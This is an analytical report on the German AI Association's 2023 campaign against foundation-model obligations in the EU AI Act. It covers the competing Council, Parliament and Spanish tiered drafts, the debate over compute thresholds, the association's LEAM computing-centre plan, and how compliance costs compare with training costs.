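# The German AI Association's 2023 opposition to foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

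## The draft rules for foundation models and the association that opposed them

In 2023 the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), an industry body of AI start-ups and smaller companies, campaigned against duties that EU lawmakers wanted the AI Act to place on developers of foundation models. The European Commission had proposed the act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and the EU institutions reached political agreement on it in December 2023. The association argued that such duties would protect large US companies from European competitors, but it accepted some transparency duties for developers. Whether its argument holds depends a good deal on which draft is considered, because the drafts placed different duties on different companies.

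A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is the familiar example. One company can build a translation program on such a model and another a tool for sorting job applications, and neither has to train anything large itself. The dispute turned on how to divide the work of compliance between the developer, who builds the model, and the deployer, who uses it in a product or service. (The legal texts call the developer a "provider". A deployer who sells a product built on someone else's model can be a provider too, of that product.)

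### A law about uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use, regardless of the underlying technology. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, for instance in hiring or critical infrastructure. A model without a set purpose had no obvious place in this scheme. In a commentary on the negotiations, the law firm Taylor Wessing attributes the gap to how few people outside the field had heard of such models in April 2021. The proposal mentioned them only in recital 60, part of the explanatory preamble, under which suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that had to comply.

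The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, must both approve the final text of a law of this kind. Each first settles its own version of the Commission's text. Their negotiators then bargain over a single text in closed meetings known as trilogues, which the Commission also attends. The country that holds the six-month presidency negotiates for the Council. Spain held it in the second half of 2023 and needed a mandate from the member states' ambassadors for what it offered. Its preparatory note of 17 October 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lists political sessions on 14 June, 18 July and 2–3 October, and four technical meetings in the following fortnight. In the note, Spain asked the ambassadors for a revised mandate before the session of 24 October.

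### The Council's title on general-purpose AI

The Council acted first. According to Taylor Wessing, people were already calling for rules on general-purpose AI by August 2021. The Slovenian presidency responded with an article that exempted such AI from the Act unless someone put it to a regulated use. In 2022, the French presidency reversed this and proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might be put to a high-risk use, and the Czech presidency finished the text. The ambassadors agreed on it on 18 November 2022, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, so the Council's text was not a response to it.

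The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) added a title with three articles on general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning systems that their provider intends for generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. Under Article 4b, general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" or as components of them would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management and technical documentation. The provider would check conformity itself, keep the documentation for ten years and give the necessary information to companies that built high-risk products on the system.

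These requirements would apply only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, adapting them to general-purpose systems. The Commission had to do this within 18 months of the AI Act's entry into force, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Article 4c exempted providers from these duties if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system.

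In *Towards the finish line* (2023), its July position paper for the trilogues, KI Bundesverband told lawmakers that Article 4b of the Council's text would classify all general-purpose AI as high-risk. The article's duties in fact depended on a possible high-risk use. The association mentioned neither this condition nor the exemption in Article 4c when it described the Council's approach.

Other opponents of regulating models read the text more narrowly. Bitkom (2023), the association of Germany's digital industry, wrote that the duties covered systems that may be used in high-risk AI, that they applied only to the extent set by an implementing act, and that providers could avoid them by excluding such uses. The centre-right opposition in the German parliament went further, holding in its July 2023 motion that the Council had agreed to keep generative AI largely out of the Act until the Commission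 had studied the consequences (CDU/CSU-Fraktion, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, 2023). The Spanish presidency, like Bitkom, described the Council's rules as covering systems that may be used in high-risk AI, in a later note to the ambassadors under the same formal title (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023).

The association exaggerated, but the Council's text could still have applied very widely to large language models. Article 4b required providers to read "intended purpose" as "possible use", and almost any capable language model could possibly sort job applications. A developer of such a model would therefore automatically meet the condition and have to rely on the exemption, which did not help developers who wanted customers in hiring or public services. Nobody could tell how heavy the duties would be before the implementing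 act existed. The association also complained about this uncertainty, and Bitkom (2022) had already objected to leaving so central a question to the EU's administration.

### The Parliament's Article 28b

ChatGPT had changed the politics of the Act by the time the European Parliament voted on it. The CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag called the chatbot a watershed and noted that no digital application had reached 100 million users so quickly. On 14 June 2023, members of the European Parliament adopted their version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's online procedure summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

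The text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted went straight to the model. Its new Article 28b bound every provider of a foundation model, before the model reached the market, whether the provider sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The article contained no threshold of size, revenue or computing power. It would also have bound foreign companies that served the EU market: Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's briefing, stresses the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Each provider had to:

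- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, both to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and document those it could not remove;
- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks on the suitability of the sources and on possible biases;
- design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life, and test it for these, with independent experts taking part in the evaluation;
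- reduce energy use and waste according to standards still to come, and make it possible to measure the model's consumption;
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that companies further down the chain could meet their own duties;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The provider had to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. A fourth paragraph added duties for providers of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. They had to make clear to people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. The paragraph also covered anyone who specialised an existing foundation model into a generative system, so a start-up that had never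 trained a large model could fall under part of Article 28b by adapting one.

The duties were many but softer than those for high-risk uses. The Parliament stated in recital 60g that they "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems", and the law firm CMS interprets the article the same way in its *AI Act*. In recital 60h, the Parliament conceded that outside auditors did not yet have the methods to certify such models, and it relied on developers' own assessments, with independent evaluators as one possible aid. A developer who followed official technical standards could presume that the model complied. But those standards did not exist yet, so in the summer of 2023 a small company had little guidance on how much testing words like "appropriate" required.

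The Parliament explained in the same recital 60g that a company building on someone else's model has no control over how the developer made it and has less power in the relationship. It therefore wanted the developer to bear part of the responsibility. In a neighbouring article, it also released start-ups and smaller companies from unfair contract terms imposed by a larger supplier of components for high-risk AI. On paper, the Parliament's text offered something to small deployers, and the association had many such members.

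### Who the association spoke for

In its July paper, the association described itself as Germany's largest AI industry association, with more than 400 smaller companies, start-ups and entrepreneurs as members. Jörg Bienert, its president, signed the foreword. Daniel Abbou, its managing director, and several outside experts, including the law professor Philipp Hacker, were among the authors. Tina Klüwer of K.I.E.Z., a centre for AI start-ups, cited a survey run with the association in which the average German AI start-up was three years old and had three employees.

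Very few companies of that size train foundation models. Aleph Alpha did, and it was the most prominent developer in the association's campaign. Of the companies that contributed statements to the July paper, only Aleph Alpha introduced itself as a provider of large language models. The others included Alexander Thamm GmbH, which builds AI applications for clients; retorio, which sells video-based staff training; and super.AI, which extracts information from documents using its own, open-source and third-party models, including GPT-4. The association illustrated the paper with pictures from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model.

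The KI Bundesverband paper made one case for both Aleph Alpha and super.AI, although their positions differed. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, objected in the paper that Article 28b shifted responsibility upstream to developers. Sina Youn of super.AI worried that her company, as a downstream user, would have to hope that OpenAI complied with the Act, and she asked whether it would have to stop using a model if it suspected that OpenAI had not. Her concern supports clearer rules for developers at least as much as it supports fewer rules. If the Act had moved work from developers to deployers, Aleph Alpha would have gained and super.AI might have been worse off.

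Two larger German bodies lobbied on the same point. Bitkom represents more than 2,200 companies with a yearly turnover of 200 billion euros in Germany. Its members include, by its own description, almost all global players, and 7 percent have their headquarters in the United States. With such a membership, Bitkom was unlikely to claim that regulation would help US companies against European ones, and its October 2023 paper on foundation models does not contain that claim. Bitkom argues there that risk arises from how a model is used. It gives the example of a single model used for both a skin-cancer test and a recruitment system. The test has to take skin colour into account, the recruitment system must not, and the model's developer cannot know which of them a customer will build.

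Bitkom and the association wanted opposite changes to the draft. Bitkom wanted to drop the Parliament's approach and improve the Council's rules on general-purpose systems, while the association wanted the Act to define foundation models and wanted the definition of general-purpose AI removed.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) represents industry as a whole, including manufacturers that mostly buy AI or build it into their products. Its September 2023 position paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, edited by Polina Khubbeeva, lists the BDI's preferred version of each article of the Act and lists "none" for Article 28b. The BDI wanted to delete the copyright summary and the general duty to assess risks, arguing that a developer cannot mitigate the risks of an unknown use. But it accepted that the final Act needed some strategy for models without a specific purpose, and it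 asked for limited information duties so that developers could not monopolise what their customers needed to know.

### The three tiers of October 2023

The negotiators thus had one text about systems and their possible uses and another about models regardless of use. Spain responded with a tiered approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for a few. In July the CDU/CSU parliamentary group had made a similar proposal, to limit the documentation duties of Article 28b to very large developers listed by name in the Act. The Spanish note of 17 October gave the ambassadors "landing zones", which described where a compromise might lie, but it did not yet contain legal wording.

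The European AI Forum, a Brussels lobby group, issued *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* on 24 October 2023 with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The statement summarises the plan. The first tier covered every foundation model. Developers would document the model and its training process, evaluate the model on benchmarks, and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The second tier covered "very capable" foundation models, which the presidency proposed to identify by the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Vetted outside testers would also red-team these models. The third tier covered general-purpose AI systems in wide use, meaning those with more than a certain number of registered business or retail users.

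An AI Office inside the Commission would help enforce the rules. The Council of the EU note suggested a possible levy on models and systems in the upper two tiers to pay for the office's additional staff. Google (2023), one of the companies most likely to fall into those tiers, argued in a lobbying paper that month that voluntary codes or similar forums should decide which models qualified and what their developers had to do.

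The tiers made a big difference to the claim about US companies. Article 28b would have put the same duties on a German start-up as on OpenAI. The Spanish plan would have put the stricter duties mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe, as Taylor Wessing pointed out. The lighter first tier would still have applied to Aleph Alpha.

The plan seemed to be working at the trilogue of 24 October. The negotiators settled the wording of Article 6, on which uses count as high-risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) adds that they developed general guidance on the more powerful foundation models. They set the next session for 6 December and hoped it would be the last, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations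 between EU Council and European Parliament*. The member states were less united than this suggests. Bitkom's October paper already welcomed a joint paper by France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland, and a statement by the German government. Bitkom understood both as aiming to take foundation models out of the Act altogether.

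## What the association objected to and what it proposed instead

The association responded to the Parliament's text with a press release on 14 June 2023, the day of the vote, and a position paper in July. On 24 October, a European network it had helped found responded to the Spanish plan. The objections changed little over these four months, but the list of acceptable duties grew from a single label to a fairly detailed scheme.

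### The press release and the open letter

In the June release, KI Bundesverband (2023) accused the Parliament of an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology. It argued that the extra duties put foundation models under general suspicion, as if they were high-risk applications, although the Parliament had stated the opposite in its recitals. Daniel Abbou, the managing director, said European companies would face dangerously high compliance costs, which he did not quantify, and considerable liability risks. He added that European foundation models might never emerge and that large US technology companies would gain a further advantage.

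The association offered one alternative for these models, a general duty to label AI-generated content, which it expected to give users more transparency without hindering innovation. Such a label shows readers that a machine wrote the text, but it does not give a company that wants to build a product on the model any information about the training data or the developer's tests.

Later that month, Abbou and Jörg Bienert, the association's president, signed *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an open letter to the EU institutions. More than 150 executives signed, from companies as different as Airbus and Dr. Oetker, according to *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, Krempl and Hahn's report for the German technology site Heise. They included three founders of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The signatories shared the association's worries about costs and liability, and warned that these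 would drive innovative companies abroad and lead investors to withdraw their capital from European models.

The association did not deny the need for regulation. It considered transparency in development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release essential, but it did not want the law to prescribe them through a rigid compliance procedure. It wanted the law to state broad principles and an EU-level expert body to work out the details with industry and adapt them as the technology changed.

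Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's negotiators, replied that "the aggressive lobby of a few" was hijacking serious companies. He said the draft required transparency and "nothing else", but Article 28b also obliged developers to reduce risks, check their datasets and test their models.

### The case against Article 28b

The July paper contains the fullest version of the argument, with foundation models as the first of its five topics. In it, KI Bundesverband granted that such models "need to be handled carefully" because of their potentially massive impact. Its basic objection was that risk comes from what people do with a model, and it argued that the Parliament had abandoned the Act's original focus on uses by regulating models. It said a model without an intended purpose should not count as high-risk, but a company that deliberately puts one to a high-risk use should carry the high-risk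 duties.

Detlef Eckert, a consultant who co-wrote the paper, added that generative AI would become a building block of almost all applications, so the Act would in effect regulate all AI. That point can also support the Parliament's position, because if hundreds of products run on one model, a flaw in its training data can turn up in all of them. The developer can fix the flaw once, whereas each customer would have to look for it separately.

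Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha argued that a developer cannot reduce risks, assess bias in its data sources or prevent unlawful content without clearly understanding how customers intend to use the model. He also wrote that environmental impact depends on the customers' infrastructure and that global copyright law is so complex that compliance is virtually impossible.

His point is most convincing for bias, where the right correction can differ from one product to the next. It is weaker for illegal content and energy use. The Parliament asked developers to address *reasonably foreseeable* risks, and a developer doesn't need to know who the customers are to foresee that somebody will ask a chatbot for illegal content. Developers also use a good deal of energy in training, before any customer is involved.

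The association also made the fair procedural complaint that the Commission's original impact assessment covered neither the Council's additions on general-purpose AI nor the Parliament's on foundation models, so developers faced costs they could not predict. The complaint applies more strongly to the Parliament than to the Council, which had at least provided for an impact assessment before the duties it proposed took effect.

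The argument about small firms is mostly about fixed costs. Writing technical documentation for a model may take a company of ten people as much work as a company of ten thousand, and the smaller company has far less revenue to pay for it. The July paper supports this with statements from members and experts. For instance, Tina Klüwer of the start-up centre K.I.E.Z. wrote that young companies already carried the costs of EU data protection law. The paper contains no estimate of what Article 28b would cost a developer.

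The association wanted the duties for high-risk AI to be more proportionate to a company's size, and it asked for an EU investment plan to help start-ups pay for initial compliance. But it saw little value in the Council's proposal to exempt microenterprises from the requirement to have a quality management system for high-risk AI, because start-ups aim to grow and would soon be too large to qualify. Companies could outgrow any relief that ends at a certain size in the same way.

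The association wanted liability rules to distinguish clearly between those who develop open-source foundation models and those who market them commercially. It argued that developers who gave components away for free should not be liable for what others sold.

### How rules could protect the largest companies

In his foreword to the July paper, Bienert turned the point about costs into a claim about competition. This entrenchment claim, that duties on foundation models would protect large US companies from European competitors, has several steps. With the open letter's point about investors added, they are:

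1. Large US and Chinese companies consolidated their lead before the EU had any rules for these models.
2. New duties impose costs on all developers, and the costs weigh more on small companies than on large ones.
3. The large companies "will cope with any regulation", while European developers grow more slowly, fail to raise money or leave.
4. Because the rules keep competitors out, large companies "will even ask for further regulation", which gives them "a defensible moat".
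5. Their dominance grows, and the EU comes to depend on foreign technology.

The second step is plausible, but the third does not follow from it. An unequal cost can still be too small to decide who competes, particularly when training the model is itself so expensive. The association gave no figures in June or July that would settle this.

The association had some independent support. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warned in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that applying every duty in full to both large and small providers would consolidate the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bruegel nevertheless considered the new duties positive steps in principle. Its warning was about uniform duties, so it is an argument against Article 28b but a much weaker one against a plan with lighter duties for smaller developers.

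Bienert's remark about companies that ask for regulation is harder to assess, since a company may support a rule for several reasons. The behaviour of US companies in 2023 did not fully match it. As Krempl and Hahn noted, *TIME* had reported that OpenAI successfully lobbied to weaken key parts of the Act. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed the same open letter as Bienert.

### Aleph Alpha, super.AI and the July list

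As a developer, Aleph Alpha objected to the duties in Article 28b. Sina Youn of super.AI, a deployer that depended on OpenAI to fulfil those duties, asked who would be liable if OpenAI did not.

In the worst case, Youn wrote, super.AI would have to give up its broad platform, which ran on the best models on the market, and sell narrower products based on its own, possibly weaker, models. That would disrupt its staffing plans and its next round of venture capital. Her difficulty came from being unable to check her supplier. She, too, presented it as a complaint about the AI Act, but she would have faced it without the Act whenever GPT-4 made a costly mistake in a customer's documents.

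The association tried to accommodate both companies in a one-page outline. It would accept these duties for developers of foundation models:

- reasonable requirements for transparency and data governance;
- tests of the model's behaviour on critical issues, possibly with benchmarks that a certification authority designs and supervises;
- documentation for the authorities on demand, for example on the sources of training data and on safety measures;
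- disclaimers;
- documented cybersecurity tests according to EU standards.

Companies that use the models commercially would have high-risk duties only when they deliberately use them for high-risk purposes. They would do lighter impact assessments and tell end users about the model's capabilities and limits.

The association's proposal overlaps considerably with the article it called largely unworkable. Both cover data governance, documentation, evaluation and cybersecurity. The association left out the broad duty to mitigate risks to things such as democracy and the environment, along with the energy rules, the quality management system, the EU database and the copyright summary. On testing, it was bolder in one respect than the Parliament, which had doubted that outside auditors had the methods to certify such models.

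The outline helped Aleph Alpha more than super.AI. Developers would show their documentation to the authorities on request, but the association listed no specific duty to give it to companies that build on the model, so Youn would still have had to hope that developers shared it. The association addressed this problem directly only in its November statement, when it called for developers to provide enough documentation for deployers to comply and manage their liability.

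### The October proposal for open and closed models

The European AI Forum issued the reply to the Spanish plan with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, and the German AI Association did not itself sign it. However, the association calls itself the initiator of the Forum on its *European AI Forum* page. According to a profile on openresearch.amsterdam, it founded the Forum with its Croatian and French counterparts, and the initiative began in June 2020. In a statement of 30 November 2023, the German AI Association (2023) also wrote, "we have voiced specific concerns" about tiers that rely on computing power. It is reasonable to read the October objections as the association's own, though other national associations also had a say in the Forum.

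The European AI Forum and the companies complained that Spain had left the duties for all models vague and had not said how developers could protect business secrets. They did not oppose tiers as such, but proposed that stricter duties depend on whether a developer publishes its model rather than on how much computing went into it.

Every developer would have to document the model in detail. The Forum's list includes the training data, the people who helped to adapt the model through feedback, evaluation results, environmental impact, the training code, configuration settings and telemetry from training. Every developer would also carry out internal red-teaming, using a method that the AI Office would develop with stakeholders, and would disclose information to the authority if it raised an alert.

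Developers of open models would have no further duties. A model would count as open if its developer published the model, the documentation relevant to risk and a guide to responsible use. Before releasing a closed model, its developer would also have to get vetted outsiders to red-team it and set up a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including systemic ones. After release, independent auditors would regularly check compliance on behalf of the AI Office. The developer would also have to inform the companies that build on the model, which is roughly what super.AI had needed in July.

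Aleph Alpha had partly changed its position. In July, Andrulis had called risk mitigation infeasible for a developer who does not know the intended use. In October, his company endorsed a plan that required risk mitigation for every closed model, regardless of use.

The plan would have placed the heaviest duties on closed models such as GPT-4, and in that respect it answered the entrenchment claim. But a European start-up that sold access to an unpublished model would have faced the same duties, however small it was. The test for openness required developers to publish "subject to issues of intellectual property rights and maintaining business secrets", so a company could have withheld what it regarded as secret and still claimed the lighter regime. The Forum complained in the same statement about "open-washing", the practice of presenting a closed model as open.

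Openness is also a questionable measure of risk. Publishing a model has the advantage of letting outsiders examine it, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Under the Forum's plan, a very capable open model would have reached the public without any mandatory outside test. The Forum had criticised Spain for straying from the Act's focus on risk and use, but its own plan divided models by openness instead.

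### Computing power as a yardstick

The Forum objected to Spain's test for "very capable" models, which was the amount of computing used in training. It argued that this amount has no impact on a model's risk and no correlation with its capabilities, that any threshold would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. Parts of this argument have held up well, but others were already wrong in 2023.

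The Forum defined FLOPS as floating-point operations *per second*, which measures hardware speed, but a training threshold must be based on the total number of operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate that total by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. For example, chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed for a combined 200,000 hours, perform about 10²³ operations.

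The chips in that example are GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train most large models. The Forum had it backwards when it stated that the number of FLOPs generally relates to the use of CPUs, a computer's general-purpose processors, rather than GPUs.

The claim about capabilities was also mistaken. By 2022, researchers had repeatedly found that language models improve smoothly and predictably with more computing in pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) recounts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an expert study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) present data on 231 language models, in which those with more training compute were clearly better at predicting the next piece of text. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a separate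 paper with the same main title, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Lennart Heim worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

The Forum could have made the better argument that compute is only loosely linked to performance. A model that predicts text well may not do a particular job well. Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and average performance across many tasks as weak, and they do not consider compute a reliable guide to performance on any single task. Researchers still disagree about how far the link extends. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that performance on specific tasks does not always rise steadily with scale, while *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream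 Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) offers a simple law that predicts benchmark accuracy from training FLOPs.

The Forum's argument about risk was stronger. Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood", and that a dangerous capability may become less dangerous as society builds defences. But the Forum's claim of "no impact" is too strong. It acknowledged that very capable models can pose increased risks, so if compute is a rough guide to capability, it is at least an indirect guide to risk.

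A regulator also has to choose which models to examine before it knows how risky they are, and a crude compute threshold may be good enough for that. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports thresholds in this limited role, as a "useful pre-screen". The final AI Act uses compute in much the same way. *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

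Thresholds have become easier to get around since 2023 because developers have found ways to improve models without much more training. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training, using about 2 percent of the original compute, raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent. Newer models can also use more compute on each answer, and *Beyond Training* finds no existing threshold regime that imposes duties based on that use.

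The Forum's prediction about constant updating has proved the most accurate. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOPs, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOPs and reviewing it twice a year. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), a commentary for the news service MLex, the Commission had not committed to any update by April 2026. The 10²⁵ threshold was still in force that September.

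A fixed threshold that once covered only the leading companies gradually covers those further behind. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had by then pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms.

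## LEAM and the dispute over what holds European developers back

Two years before the Parliament adopted Article 28b, the association was already attributing Europe's weakness in foundation models to a shortage of resources. On 30 June 2021 Jörg Bienert presented Large European AI Models, or LEAM, at a conference organised by AI associations from eight European countries. He argued that American and Chinese companies dominated the field and that their models might soon replace other kinds of AI, leaving Europe dependent on them. KI Bundesverband (2021) listed six aims in its statement on the launch: large training datasets, more support for research, a European computing infrastructure, an organisation to keep improving the models, open-source release, and ways to check that models met European values. It mentioned data protection law only as a standard for the datasets to meet.

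### A computing centre for open models

Forty representatives of business, science and society developed a first concept in 2022. The German economics ministry then commissioned a feasibility study from the association, which published it on 24 January 2023. About 75 percent of large AI models then came from the United States and 15 percent from China, according to a KI Bundesverband press release (2023).

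KI Bundesverband produced the study *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* ("Large AI models for Germany") with eight partners: the research institutes DFKI and Fraunhofer IAIS, the internet industry association eco, two law firms and three companies that build or use AI. Several of them could expect to use the proposed centre or work with it, so the study is better evidence of how to build the centre than of how badly Germany needed it.

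From surveys and interviews, the partners identified three main challenges, and did not include regulation among them: finding enough experts, good data and computing power. Article 28b did not exist yet, but the Council had adopted its rules on general-purpose AI seven weeks earlier. Some companies saw European standards as a selling point. Patrick Bunk, founder of the media-analysis company Ubermetrics, one of the partners, expected European data protection standards to make his customers more willing to accept open European models.

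The partners proposed two bodies. A publicly funded institute would develop foundation models, release them as open source and help others train their own. A service company would adapt models for business customers, run applications for them, rent out chips and sell advice. The company could pay market salaries, while the institute would have to follow public-sector pay scales, which would make it harder to hire AI engineers. The state would give start-ups vouchers for computing time, mainly to adapt existing models and build products on them.

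EU state-aid law, which restricts subsidies that distort competition between companies, shaped much of this plan. Under the Commission's framework for research funding, developing software for open-source release does not count as an economic activity, but renting out chips does. A public facility can use up to 20 percent of its yearly capacity for closely related commercial work without bringing its whole subsidy under the restrictions. The association therefore reserved 80 percent of LEAM's capacity for open-source research and development, by companies as well as universities, and the rest for commercial use.

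That 20 percent is about 900 chips for all commercial customers combined. A company such as Aleph Alpha could have used the larger share only for models it was willing to publish.

The partners based their cost estimate on Selene, a supercomputer owned by the US chipmaker Nvidia. They assumed 560 of its DGX A100 machines with eight chips each, or 4,480 in total, at a price of €260 million.

| Item | Cost per year | Assumption |
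|---|---|---|
| Hardware | €65.0 million | €260 million, written off over four years |
| Electricity | €19.3 million | €0.35 per kilowatt-hour |
| Staff | €9.0 million | 60 people at €150,000 each |
| Server space and offices | €1.6 million | Rented |
| Total | €94.9 million | About €380 million over four years |

The electricity figure is too high by the partners' own assumptions. It is the cost of running at peak power all year, but they expected an average load of 65 percent, which would cost almost €7 million less. They also considered buying computing time from a cloud provider, for about €59 million a year in total.

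An hour on one LEAM chip would have cost about €2.25, roughly the market price at the time, even if the machine never stood idle. The benefits would have been enough chips in one place, which no dedicated AI centre in Europe then offered, and public money for open projects. The plan would also have left Germany dependent on an American chip supplier, although the partners named alternatives.

### What Germany and the EU funded

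The association argued for both lighter rules and more money in the summer of 2023. In its July paper on the AI Act, it asked for an EU investment plan but did not mention LEAM. It mentioned LEAM on 23 August in its response to the research ministry's action plan on AI (KI Bundesverband, 2023). In that response, Bienert said Germany urgently needed more supercomputing capacity to train large models. The association complained that the government had raised its AI strategy budget to €5 billion but had spent only €1.28 billion by May.

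Complaints about regulation and about the shortage of chips can both be justified, but the shortage matters more for anyone who wants to train a large model. A developer without enough chips cannot train one under any law, so lighter rules would help only the few who already have enough.

The government had been noncommittal about LEAM in March, when it answered questions from the far-right AfD group in the Bundestag. In its written reply, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, it called the association's 2022 investment estimate of €300 million plausible. But it promised no funding and said it was still examining the options, including the use of existing computing centres. It rejected the association's view that a lack of computing power acutely threatened digital sovereignty. It also pointed to four AI service centres, for which the research ministry had set aside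 €55 million until 2025.

LEAM survived in a smaller form. In July 2025, two and a half years after the study, the association and eco announced that LEAM GmbH, the company set up to carry out the plan, would establish a Centre for Sovereign AI in Hürth, in the Rhenish lignite-mining area. According to eco's *Start Signal for LEAM in the Rhenish Mining Area* (2025), the planned public funding was about €130 million, a third of what the study had called for, plus private capital. LEAM had not yet received the public money but could now apply for it from a programme supporting the region's economic transition.

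The association also leads Soofi, a project to build open German foundation models, and Bienert manages it alongside LEAM GmbH, according to Rise of AI's conference profile *Jörg Bienert*. The economics ministry gave Soofi €20 million for the period to July 2026, and the goal was a model with 100 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training (KI Bundesverband, *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa*, 2025). Deutsche Telekom (2025) said when it won the contract for the computing infrastructure that the new model was meant to replace Teuken, which has 7 billion parameters.

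In June 2026 Soofi (2026) announced a first model that was smaller than that goal. Soofi S has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them at a time. The consortium trained it on 27 trillion tokens, or fragments of text and code, and reported the best German-language results among comparable open models. Ermisch (2026) reports in *AI made in Germany* that training took weeks on up to 1,024 chips and that the consortium was still preparing the general release in September. Bienert told Ermisch that Europe had received a wake-up call in June, when the US authorities blocked foreign companies' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overnight.

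European institutions paid for similar projects elsewhere. In May 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS and the research centre AI Sweden obtained 8.8 million GPU hours on a supercomputer in Barcelona, according to the institute's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024). LEAM's whole machine would have supplied that many hours in about 82 days, though on older chips. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* put the total budget of OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions and companies, at €37.4 million, and LEAM would have cost two and a half times that much each year.

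The EU now plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, more than 20 times as many as LEAM wanted. Deutsche Telekom, Ionos, SAP, Siemens and the Schwarz Group tried but failed to agree on a joint German bid, according to heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now*.

In October 2026 the German government announced a cooperation with Nvidia to bring more chips to Germany, reportedly for hundreds of millions of euros. Researchers who had assessed the plan in advance for the Science Media Center considered it sensible but no substitute for Europe's own hardware and software (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*).

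### Compliance costs and the cost of training

One way to test the entrenchment claim is to compare compliance costs with the cost of training large models, as given in LEAM's budget.

The cost of the quality management system required by Article 28b is reasonably well documented. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which Renda and colleagues wrote for the Commission in 2021, puts the initial cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing, and the upkeep at about €71,400 a year. These figures are only a rough guide because they were estimated for high-risk AI. A developer would also have had to pay for testing, documentation and data checks.

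Even at the upper end, setting up the quality management system and running it for a year would have cost about 0.4 percent of LEAM's yearly budget. The association's later study with the investment firm General Catalyst reportedly put compliance at €200,000 a year per start-up, or about 0.2 percent of that budget. But a figure per start-up is a poor guide to what Article 28b would have cost a company that trains large models. If all the duties had cost ten times as much as the quality management system, the total would still have been less than 5 percent of LEAM's budget.

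The upper estimate for the quality management system, however, equaled more than 40 percent of Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023. That revenue was less than €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. But Aleph Alpha relied on investors' money, as developers of large models generally do in their early years. In November 2023, while the negotiations in Brussels were still under way, it announced a financing package of more than $500 million, although research funding made up much of the total.

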